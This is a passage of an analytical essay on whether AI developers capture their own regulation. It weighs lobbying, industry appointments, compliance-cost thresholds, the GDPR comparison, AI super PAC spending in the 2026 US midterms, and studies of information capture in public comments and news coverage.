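| United States | 54.0 | 21.1 |
| Japan | 92.5 | 42.8 |

Gawande and colleagues acknowledge that including customers was bound to lower the estimates. The data showed the size of the drop, which was more than half in over 30 countries. But an estimate of 21 is still high. The American estimates are also so imprecise that neither quite rules out, at the usual level of statistical confidence, a government that cares only about welfare. Rival lobbies probably explain part of the puzzle but leave much of it unsolved.

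Applying a figure of 21 from tariffs to AI would be unwise. If it did hold, a clause worth $100 million to a large developer could pass only if it cost society less than about $4.8 million, so money alone would buy small technical favours much more easily than a serious barrier to competition. A barrier would also have well-funded opponents, because chip designers and cloud companies earn more when more laboratories buy compute.

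The model also implies that if a safety rule prevents more harm than it causes, L is negative, and a politician who cares about welfare at all will pass the rule without any contribution. Large developers could then gain from the rule without having paid for it. This implication is easy to miss when the model is applied to trade policy.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a US government council that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators basic economics and save everyone money. He found that many of them already knew it, and that some industries were afraid he would get rid of costly rules.

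Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) uses the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to shut for the day. Regulators are content too, since a simple rule is easy to enforce. Yandle thought businesses gain most from regulation when there is a real public concern whose "solution" also brings them money.

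The "bootleggers and Baptists" theory describes AI safety politics better than pure regulatory capture does, because it allows for sincere supporters. It also leaves open whether a law is any good. Sunday closing laws might reduce drunkenness even if bootleggers profit from them. But the theory is easy to apply after the fact, because nearly every regulation has both a moral argument and someone who benefits.

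The details of the rules a developer supports are a better test of its motives. A developer that mainly wants safety should accept exemptions for companies whose models pose little danger, while one that mainly wants protection from rivals should resist those exemptions and prefer the kind of rule that most reliably keeps competitors out. Stigler thought that was licensing, since working without a licence is a crime.

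### From licences to voluntary testing

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that the government would have to step in to limit the dangers of increasingly capable AI, as O'Brien (2023) reported in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*. He proposed an agency that would license powerful models and could revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. According to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*, this was his "number one" recommendation.

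On 8 May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. Executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave testified beside him, and all four witnesses urged a hands-off approach, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* of the hearing (2025).

Altman has kept to that position since. In June 2026 he asked Congress to reject any requirement for federal sign-off and to spend more on the Commerce Department's model testing, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. This would make the government better able to evaluate models without giving it the authority to block them. In September he called the government's voluntary review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process", Axios reported in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The review can give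 officials access to a model for up to 30 days before release.

If OpenAI had wanted licences mainly to keep rivals out, its change of position is strange. It had more competitors in 2025 than in 2023, so a barrier would have been more useful to it. Perhaps the request was never very serious. Asking for a licensing agency carried little risk when Congress showed little sign of creating one, and it made the company look responsible. Or Altman may have adapted to a new administration. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guesses that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes".

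A leading company also has a commercial reason to dislike rules that require government approval of new models. Suppose a new model would raise a developer's revenue by 10%, and approval takes 30 days. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would lose about $410 million, and one with annual revenue of $100 million would lose about $820,000. Both would lose about 0.8% of their annual revenue, so the delay gives the larger company no advantage, and a rule that applied only to the most capable models would delay the leader first. A large developer could therefore support reporting requirements and oppose approval requirements purely out of self-interest.

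### The investors' charge and the laboratories' reply

In a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied Yandle's terms to AI. He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and as the bootleggers, AI executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved companies protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering.

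The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson makes a more general version of the argument in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He draws on Olson and Stigler to argue that laws written for a specific technology tend to entrench incumbents, because companies like Google and Facebook are organised enough to shape them. He would rather rely on general law, such as fraud and negligence law, which courts can apply to AI as to anything else.

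The laboratories reply that the rules they support spare small companies. In 2023 OpenAI said that licences should apply only above a high level of capability, so that start-ups and open-source projects could operate without them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Sacks's accusation by pointing out that start-ups are among the company's most important customers, and that the California law it supported exempts companies with revenues below $500 million.

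Both sides have money at stake. Andreessen's firm owns shares in start-ups that would benefit from lighter rules, so by his own reasoning he could be a bootlegger too. Amodei's point about customers is true, but most start-ups that buy access to Claude, Anthropic's model, are not trying to build a competitor to it. The companies that could threaten Anthropic are a much smaller group with enough capital to train a frontier model. The argument therefore depends on what a safety law would cost those companies.

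### What compliance costs a large firm and a small one

Suppose that obeying a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year, whatever its size. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 10% for one with revenue of $100 million, and perhaps more than the smaller company's entire profit. If the law applied to both, the critics would have a strong case that it protects the largest firms from rivals.

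Thresholds affect whether safety rules protect the largest firms from rivals. For example, a law could have the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's and require smaller developers to produce a basic report that costs $500,000.

| Developer | Cost with no thresholds | Cost with both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion revenue, above 10^26 | 0.02% of revenue | 0.02% |
| $600 million revenue, above 10^26 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
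| $100 million revenue, above 10^26 | 10% | 0.5% |
| $100 million revenue, below 10^26 | 10% | Nothing |

The smallest companies gain the most from the revenue-based exemptions. A well-funded new laboratory also gains, since it may spend billions of dollars on compute long before it has much revenue. Mid-sized companies are still at a disadvantage. A company that grows from $499 million to $501 million in revenue would see its compliance costs rise from $500,000 to $10 million, which might lead it to delay growth or sell itself to a larger company.

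Compute thresholds work differently, because a developer that reaches one has already spent a lot of money. A run of 10^26 operations takes roughly 100,000 H100 chips for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours, which would cost $180 million at an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour. Compliance would add less than 6% to the cost of the run, so the cost of chips is a much bigger barrier than the cost of compliance. Compliance would add far less to the laboratory's total spending, which also covers experiments, data and staff.

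By the same calculation, a training run at Europe's threshold of 10^25 would cost about $18 million, so a $10 million compliance cost would raise the total by more than half. Lowering a threshold to catch more of the dangerous models can therefore turn compliance from a minor expense into a serious obstacle for smaller developers. Leaving a threshold unchanged gradually has the same effect, because cheaper computing lets smaller companies reach it.

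Fixed costs may also differ between companies that face the same duty. A large laboratory that already tests its models and publishes safety plans might spend only another $1 million to comply, while a newcomer has to set up its testing and reporting from scratch. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues suspected that large firms want this advantage. Exemptions weaken this version of the argument, but they don't help a mid-sized rival above the thresholds.

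### Europe's data-protection law as a comparison

The best-measured case of a technology law that helped large companies is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside companies more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after enforcement began, the websites were using 15% fewer of these companies for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the large ones, and market concentration among the companies rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from companies owned by Google and Facebook.

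The technology industry lobbied hard to weaken the GDPR while the EU was drafting it. Google and Facebook then gained market share from a law they hadn't wanted, so critics can't treat a large company's gain as good evidence that it asked for the rule. The overall effect had also faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

An important difference in scope weakens the comparison with AI safety laws. The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, including very small ones, whereas the frontier laws apply to a handful of developers and put the heaviest duties on the largest. The GDPR also changed the market partly through suppliers' customers. Websites could be liable for what their suppliers did with data, so dropping an unfamiliar supplier was the cautious choice.

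Something similar could happen in AI even under a law that exempts small developers. If a hospital or a bank bought models only from companies with a published safety plan, an exempt start-up would have to publish one or lose the sale.

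## Direct influence through appointments, lobbying and election money

Grossman and Helpman's model, in which lobbies pay politicians for favours, describes one part of the instrumental theory of the state. According to that theory, the owners of large firms get the laws they want because they know the officials, spend time in office themselves and finance the politicians who make the appointments. Since 2025 the AI industry and its investors have done all three.

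### The theory and what would count against it

In *The Power Elite* (1956), the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that the heads of America's largest corporations, its armed forces and its executive branch made the decisions that mattered most. They had attended the same schools, belonged to the same clubs and moved easily between the top posts. Ralph Miliband's *The State in Capitalist Society* (1969) made a similar case for other rich countries and added that business was by far the best-equipped pressure group. Starting with *Who Rules America?* (1967), G. William Domhoff traced how the American upper class turns wealth into policy, for instance by lobbying and funding candidates' campaigns.

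The argument that law follows the owners' wishes has three premises: owners and officials share a background and so see problems the same way, people move between firms and government and keep their loyalties, and politicians need owners' money. All three premises can be true and the conclusion still false, so evidence for the premises isn't enough to establish the conclusion.

| Premise | What would show that it affects the law | What would count against that |
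|---|---|---|
| Shared background | Officials from the industry side with owners when other officials don't | Officials from the industry act against its owners |
| Movement between posts | Policy changes after an appointment, in the direction the firm wanted | The government had settled the policy before the appointment |
| Political finance | Politicians change position once the money arrives | The better-funded side loses, or politicians vote as they would have anyway |

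The theory also needs owners to want roughly the same thing. If they don't, no law can follow the wishes of all of them.

Defenders of the theory never claimed that business wins every time. Domhoff thought the upper class set the terms under which everyone else operated, and Mills placed Congress and the lobbies around it at a middle level of power, below the elite's own decisions. A lost election is therefore better evidence against Domhoff's version than against Mills's. But for the theory to predict anything, there must be some defeats that would count against it.

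### Officials from the industry

President Trump's second administration fits the first two premises well. Trump made the venture capitalist David Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sacks later accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. Sriram Krishnan joined from Andreessen Horowitz as a senior adviser on AI. Michael Kratsios served in Trump's first administration, moved to Scale AI, which supplies training data, and then returned to run the White House science office.

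American law forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own investments, but the government can waive the rule if it considers the investments too small to influence their work. The White House gave Sacks one waiver for cryptocurrency in March 2025 and another for AI that June.

It is less clear whether these appointments changed policy. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, months before Trump chose any of the three men. But Sacks had hosted a fundraiser for Trump in June. His post may have been a reward for influence he already had, or Trump may have picked people who agreed with him.

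An official with a background in AI investment, such as Sacks, can be close to some owners of compute and hostile to others. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he was still attacking Anthropic's side of the debate in September 2026. When the resignation of an Anthropic researcher set off new calls for regulation, Sacks suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" it.

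### A trip to Austin

Access to the people who draft laws is easier to get than a presidential appointment and may matter more for the details. In late May 2026, a dozen congressional aides spent three days in Austin, Texas, on tours, dinners and briefings with executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. The ITI Institute, an arm of a technology trade association, sponsored the trip (Shaw, 2026, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*). The guests included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative directors of two Democrats who co-chair their party's AI task force.

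Four days after the aides came home, two members of Congress released the Great American AI Act. The draft, which the trade association praised, combined safety duties with a three-year override of state laws.

The trip can't have been the source of most of the draft, because nobody writes a 269-page bill in four days. It could have affected later revisions, since the sponsors published the text for discussion. The draft also gave the industry only part of what it wanted. According to Shaw, the association and its members were lobbying for an override of state laws, limits on liability and voluntary safety standards. The draft contained the override, but it also required large developers to undergo outside safety audits twice a year.

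The guest list shows only that the companies had access. Tracing the trip's influence would require comparing successive versions of the bill with the companies' requests. A clause that executives requested in Austin would be good evidence of influence if it first appeared in a later version, in wording close to theirs.

Access to lawmakers also isn't limited to one side. One of the aides worked for Representative Valerie Foushee. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that groups sceptical of AI spent over $1 million supporting her in the 2026 elections.

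### Lobbying budgets and results

OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, many times what either had spent two years earlier. Meta reported about $26 million. If lobbying success were proportional to spending, Meta should have had far more success in Washington than OpenAI or Anthropic.

The best evidence suggests that lobbying money doesn't buy policy at any fixed rate. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and three colleagues, followed 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington between 1999 and 2002, recording who was on each side, what resources each side had and what happened. On most issues policy didn't change, and the side with more money was only slightly more likely to get what it wanted.

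Baumgartner and his colleagues gave two main explanations. First, rich and poor groups, officials and members of Congress often worked together on the same side, so neither side had a monopoly on resources. Second, existing policy already reflected earlier struggles that the wealthy had often won. A business that only needs to keep what it has can succeed without outspending its opponents in a given year.

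If the second explanation is right, AI companies' lobbying budgets may buy less than the same sums would buy an older industry. Oil companies and banks can defend decades of law that they helped to shape. Frontier AI companies had almost no federal law to defend, and those that want Congress to override state laws need it to act, which is harder than keeping existing law in place.

Lobbying could still be effective despite this finding. Two equally well-funded sides may cancel each other out, as in the counteractive lobbying that Dür describes, and a firm that stopped lobbying might lose badly. Lobbyists were also already active on the 98 issues, and a company may get more from a narrow clause that nobody else has noticed.

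### The AI super PACs

The election money was larger than the lobbying money and easier to trace. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It may not give money to candidates, but it can pay for its own advertisements for or against them. Nonprofit groups can also spend money on politics, often without naming their donors.

AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to such groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on election spending, argues that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for, which is a plain modern statement of the instrumental theory. But the $180 million includes money from both Anthropic and its opponents, and they wanted different policies.

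The network Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to push for light regulation and a single national rulebook in place of state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network also set out to punish lawmakers who promoted state AI rules, according to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026).

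Public First launched months later to counter it. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the network's super PAC. Each network had one branch for Democrats and one for Republicans.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. Yet in the second quarter of 2026 the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to a super PAC backing a candidate in New York, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. This may not have broken the condition, because the nonprofit could have used other donors' money. But such conditions have limited effect. Suppose a group has $20 million from one donor and $10 million from others, and plans to spend $20 million on research and $10 million on elections.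 Requiring the first donor's money to go to research doesn't change that plan. Without that donor, however, the group would have had to cut its research or election spending.

Leading the Future's money was hard to follow for a different reason. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the group moved more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules.

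### Who spent more

Independent trackers disagree about how much AI-focused super PACs spent. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved, puts the total at $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that favour regulation. Another tracker, run by the writer Molly White, put the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

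The higher figure appeared a day before the lower one, so late filings can't explain the gap. The trackers probably count different groups as AI groups. Even if the industry side spent the whole $6.7 million difference, its total would be $34.6 million, still about $10 million less than its opponents spent.

Rouhandeh gives the opposite ranking, with over $29 million from groups that promote AI and $21 million from sceptics. But that count must have left out a large part of Public First's spending, because it includes only $11 million from sceptics in support of candidates, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting one candidate in New York. The other trackers' ranking is more believable. Curi (2026) offers some support for it in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reporting that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million by mid-October.

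These totals cover federal races and leave out state campaigns, staff and unspent funds. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million after the election. The industry side had more money but spent less of it on candidates.

### The New York primary

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The two networks put over 40% of their combined primary spending into this race.

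Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the assembly. The side backing Bores spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future, so his defeat is not a clear case of an industry removing a legislator who had regulated it, and it is poor evidence that money decides elections. CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* reported a crowded field, which gave voters many reasons to prefer somebody else.

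Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too. Suppose that, on the earlier scale from 0 to 10, Leading the Future wanted rules at 2, Bores would have voted for rules at 8 and Lasher would vote for rules at 7. Even if the advertisements alone made Bores lose, the network would have moved one House vote by one point. The network may have cared more about warning other legislators than about the seat. According to Bot Mutiny, Bores said afterwards that the spending had served to "elevate the issue of AI", which would be the opposite of what Leading the Future intended.

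### The general election

After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found from federal filings and independent race ratings that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mainly in safe seats.

The network spent more on Darline Graham than on any other candidate in a close race. Graham, a Republican, had taken over her late brother Lindsey's Senate seat in South Carolina in July. Estimates of the spending range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million, partly because some include her primary runoff. Graham had said in a debate that "we need to build data centers". Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and built a website with that name. A group supporting Andrews ran an advertisement accusing data centres of "bankrolling"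 Graham's campaign. Andrews won in a state that usually elects Republicans by large margins.

The money may therefore have both helped and hurt Graham, though nobody can tell which effect was larger. An opponent can use a donation against a candidate only if voters dislike the donor. When they do, spending can have negative influence in the sense defined earlier.

| Network | Main sources of money | General-election record |
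|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Candidates lost in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina, but won in safe seats and one Florida district |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and staff | Four Democrats won, and one of five Republicans |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Every candidate they opposed lost |

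Gage concludes that Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only South Carolina as competitive. North Carolina shows why such counts differ. The network spent $509,000 there supporting the Republican in her primary, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and she lost the general election months later. The win in Florida, by the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, wasn't in a safe seat by Gage's own account. By any of these counts, the network won very little where the result was in doubt.

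### Did AI money decide the results?

The obvious alternative explanation is the Democratic wave, in which Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won both chambers. Their average margin in the swing districts they won was roughly 13 points, according to a New York Times estimate in Allen's *The Trump obliteration* (2026). A few hundred thousand dollars of advertising would usually make little difference to margins that large.

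Public First's record is the most useful test, because the network supported candidates of both parties for their positions on AI. The Democrats it backed won in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California, while its Republicans lost in Florida, Alabama and two Texas districts. The only Republican it backed who won was Pete Ricketts, a senator from Nebraska. Party explains these results much better than the candidates' positions on AI or the network's money. If either of those had decided the races, the Republicans should have done about as well as the Democrats.

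The two groups that specialised in attacking candidates seem to have done better. Guardrails Alliance opposed five candidates and Tomorrow Together six, and all of them lost. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so together they opposed ten people, nine of them Republicans. If each Republican had an even chance of losing, all nine would lose about once in 500 elections. But if the wave had raised each one's chance of losing to 90%, all nine would lose 39% of the time without the groups' help. The real races weren't independent, which makes nine losses even less surprising. The wave can explain every loss except that of the one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California.

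AI still mattered to some voters. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, although more people named issues such as corruption and the cost of living. In a New York Times/Siena poll before the election, fewer than 0.5% named AI as the single most important issue, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Data-centre ballot measures went badly for the industry almost everywhere, but an unpopular industry may lose an election whether or not it spends money.

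### Money for certain winners

Most of Leading the Future's successes came in safe seats, where its money couldn't have changed the result. Spending there makes sense if the network had a goal other than winning elections.

It followed a model from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC Fairshake spent heavily in 2024. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) says such groups give modest sums to near-certain winners to buy or reward loyalty and to raise their own success rates. In 2026 Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates had won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

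Support for both parties fits this explanation too. By late September Leading the Future had backed more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans. The network said an AI bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about passing one must build a broad coalition. A group that wants access to whoever writes the bill would also back both parties.

It is harder to show that the access changes anything. Ritchie Torres, a New York congressman, was the only Democrat to receive more than $1 million from groups that promote AI, and Rouhandeh reports that Newsweek rated his record as leaning in favour of the industry. The money might have moved him towards the industry's position, or the groups might have funded his campaign because he already agreed with them, in which case they would have got what they wanted without influencing him.

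A fair test would compare legislators who received money with similar ones who didn't, before and after the donations. It should look at final votes, but also at meetings, amendments and committee work, where favours attract less attention. The most relevant evidence doesn't exist yet, because the new Congress first meets in January 2027.

### Whether legislators are afraid

Election spending can also influence legislators it doesn't target. Suppose a legislator thinks that if she sponsors an AI safety bill, there is a one-in-ten chance that a super PAC will spend $8 million against her, and that this would reduce her chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. Sponsoring the bill would then reduce her chance of re-election by two points on average. If the bill's popularity would raise it by only one point, she will drop the bill, and the super PAC will have changed policy without spending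 anything on her race.

Some donors entered politics because they feared this effect. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he gave money because politicians might keep quiet if they expected a rich and ruthless opponent. If such donors could halve the damage from a hostile campaign, the legislator in the example would lose one point and gain one, and would have no electoral reason to drop the bill.

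A super PAC's ability to deter lawmakers depends on its reputation, and Fairshake had a strong one. In 2024 it took credit for defeating Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. In 2026 the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to stop him from returning to the Senate, but he won. Leading the Future's only comparable victory was Bores's defeat. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear industry super PACs less after the midterms.

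Some of the industry's leaders lost confidence in the strategy. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already given more than $2 million to Public First's super PAC. Under the instrumental theory, owners can turn a firm's wealth into political power, but AI laboratories depend on employees who have their own political views and money.

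Fear may also push legislators in the other direction. Husted welcomed data centres to Ohio as lieutenant governor. When public opinion turned against them, he sponsored a bill as a senator to stop consumers from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need. He still remained the top target of groups sceptical of AI. A Republican who watched his race might conclude that supporting the industry was a bigger risk than opposing it.

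Fear of Leading the Future may still have kept legislators from introducing bills earlier. If a legislator decided not to introduce a bill in 2025 for that reason, there would be no vote and probably no document to show it. Researchers could look for such cases by asking staff at safety groups which legislators agreed to sponsor bills and then withdrew, and when. If withdrawals rose after the network's launch and fell after the midterms, deterrence would be the likely reason.

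### Why Anthropic pays for regulation

Anthropic too may be trying to buy rules that suit it. It was the largest known corporate donor to the side favouring regulation, which outspent the other side, so the critics' case against the company doesn't depend on Leading the Future's failure. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, calls the company's stock-market launch in November the culmination of a years-long campaign to exaggerate fears about AI and rig the industry's rules in its favour.

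Anthropic could profit from the gift, because its models compete with OpenAI's and a reputation for safety may attract cautious customers. The $40 million was about 0.25% of the company's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, so even a small commercial advantage could repay it. The size of the gift therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic made a sacrifice.

Expecting to profit doesn't make a donor insincere, and that applies to Andreessen and Horowitz as much as to Anthropic.

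Other critics think Anthropic is too timid. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed Amodei's proposal that developers should slow down but criticised him for apparently being unwilling to do so alone. A company that cared only about profit would refuse to slow down alone, but so might one that sincerely feared AI and expected less careful rivals to take its place.

Evidence about motives has to come from cases where a company acting on conviction would behave differently from one acting on self-interest. Anthropic could support chip export controls for either reason, because they would weaken its Chinese rivals as well as slow a technology it considers dangerous. Support for compulsory approval of the most capable models would be better evidence of conviction if Anthropic had the leading model, because the rule would delay its sales first. Data centres offer another test, because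 Anthropic needs them as much as OpenAI does. Self-interest would be a poor explanation if Anthropic's money helped to elect candidates who would both regulate AI and block new data centres, but a better one if Public First avoided such candidates however strong their safety policies were.

Donations by staff are limited evidence of conviction, because Anthropic employees who own shares benefit when the company does. The OpenAI and Google employees who gave to Public First had no obvious stake in Anthropic's success, so their gifts are better evidence of conviction, though only among those donors.

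Internal memos might clarify Anthropic's motives. They could support the critics by showing that staff recommended a threshold because of the rivals it would catch, or support the company by showing that staff accepted a loss of revenue to get a stricter rule. Until such documents appear, the most plausible explanation for Anthropic's spending is a mixture of motives. The company's stock-market launch makes this explanation easier to test, because public shareholders may object to paying for rules that reduce their returns.

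## Influence through expertise and argument

A company that made no campaign donations could still shape the law if officials learned most of what they know about AI from it, or if they already believed that whatever helps the company helps the country. These kinds of influence call for different remedies.

### Information capture and hegemony

Information capture works through control of the evidence and expertise on which rule-makers rely. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes a version in which companies bury officials in information. American agencies must consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule, and almost nothing limits how much people may send. If an agency receives 400 comments of 50 pages each, someone who reads 30 pages an hour would need 667 hours, or about 17 working weeks, to read them all. A large company can pay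 for that work, but a small charity will probably give up, leaving the agency to hear mainly from the company.

A company can win by wearing out its opponents without persuading anyone. Wagner, who draws mainly on American pollution rules, argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist, and even when nobody means to manipulate them. The accidental cases wouldn't count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition.

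The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci used the term "hegemony" for a ruling group's ability to lead by consent as well as force. Other groups come to accept its interests as everyone's, often in return for real concessions.

Two officials might reject a rule that would delay new AI models by a month for different reasons. The first can't check a company's claim that the delay would cost $10 billion. The second has checked and knows the true figure is $1 billion, but takes for granted that the country must avoid any delay. Independent economists would help only the first official.

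Hegemony is one form of the power over people's wishes that Lukes describes, and it is just as hard to prove.

### Who supplies the evidence

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, by Sarah Tran and three colleagues at the University of Washington, looks for signs that businesses overwhelm agencies with evidence in the comments they send. The researchers chose 40 dockets from the US government's register of rules and notices. Each was a proposed rule or request for information that dealt with AI and led to some government response. The dockets had attracted 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, as well as near-identical comments from mass campaigns and all supplementary attachments, which left 2,664.

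Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model then extracted the citations. The researchers marked up 101 comments by hand to check its output, and it scored between 0.81 and 0.86, where 1 means that it found every citation and invented none. They sorted 26,540 citations into websites, research articles, government documents and legal sources, mostly with fixed rules such as recognising a .gov address. Anthropic's Claude classified some of the rest, and the researchers found that 620 of the 623 answers they checked were right. Identifying the commenters was harder, and Claude gave the right industry code to 84 of 100 test organisations, although a wrong code can still put an organisation in the right broad group.

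The researchers then compared comments of equal length:

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business comment (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| University | 2.40 (1.74–3.32) |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 (1.83–2.95) |
| Government body | 2.15 (1.29–3.59) |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 (1.33–2.08) |
| Business | 1 |
| Individual | 0.62 (0.48–0.79) |

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, mostly websites, while a university comment cited nearly ten. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses did not cite themselves unusually often. 38 commenters made 55% of all self-citations, and 13 of them were civil society organisations, while ten were businesses.

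Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This is a weaker test of Wagner's theory than it looks, because Wagner's concern is volume and the study compares comments of equal length. A company that sends 60 pages may cite less per page than a charity that sends ten and still use up most of the reader's time. The study also removed attachments, which would have shown some of that volume. Businesses sent 709 of the comments, more than any other group, and the trade associations that often speak for them cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that businesses did.

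Citations also don't capture evidence that only a developer has. A laboratory's description of how its unreleased model behaves might be the most valuable evidence in the docket even if it cites nothing.

The study measures the evidence that commenters supplied, but can't show which of it officials acted on. Many of the dockets haven't produced a regulation, so there is often no final rule to compare with the comments. Findings on other rules are mixed. Tran and colleagues describe work by Susan Webb Yackee and others that found businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also describe Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies often acknowledge comments to protect themselves in court. Businesses might therefore cite less evidence than universities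 and still get more of what they ask for. To find out, researchers would have to trace individual requests from the comments into the final rules.

### Counting capture in the news

Birhane and colleagues looked for a much wider range of influence. Seven experts met every week for ten months to discuss news about AI regulation, and the team listed 27 mechanisms of capture. They include lobbying, officials moving into industry jobs, breaking or misreading existing laws, and shaping public debate. Team members then coded 100 news articles and found 249 instances of them.

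The team drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection about regulation and capture that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. A search produced 24,629 results, which the team narrowed by source, words in the title and relevance before sampling.

Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters stories, and officials changing sides appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. Neither set of articles can show how common lobbying is, because routine meetings between lobbyists and officials aren't news.

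The coding was also difficult. Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and on none for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped the labels they couldn't agree on. That would catch careless mistakes, but a different pair might have settled on different labels.

Some of the labels, such as the mechanism "government adopting industry framing", also assume what a study of capture should prove. A minister who says that rules slow innovation might have heard it from a company, reached that view independently, or said it before any company did. An article reporting the minister's statement could count as evidence of capture in all three cases.

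The researchers found capture in all but 11 articles, and those 11 all came from Reuters. Without a comparison case, it is hard to know whether that is unusual. Researchers using the same method might find as many instances in stories about drug companies or farmers. If they adapted the list to campaigners for regulation, they might also find plenty of lobbying and selective argument. The count also doesn't show that any instance led to a change in a rule.

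Birhane and colleagues write that they don't try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. But in the heading of their website summary, they make the bolder claim that "Big AI's control of narrative and regulation" is a significant threat to the rule of law. A count of news reports can't establish that. Their list is more useful as a guide to where an investigator might look.

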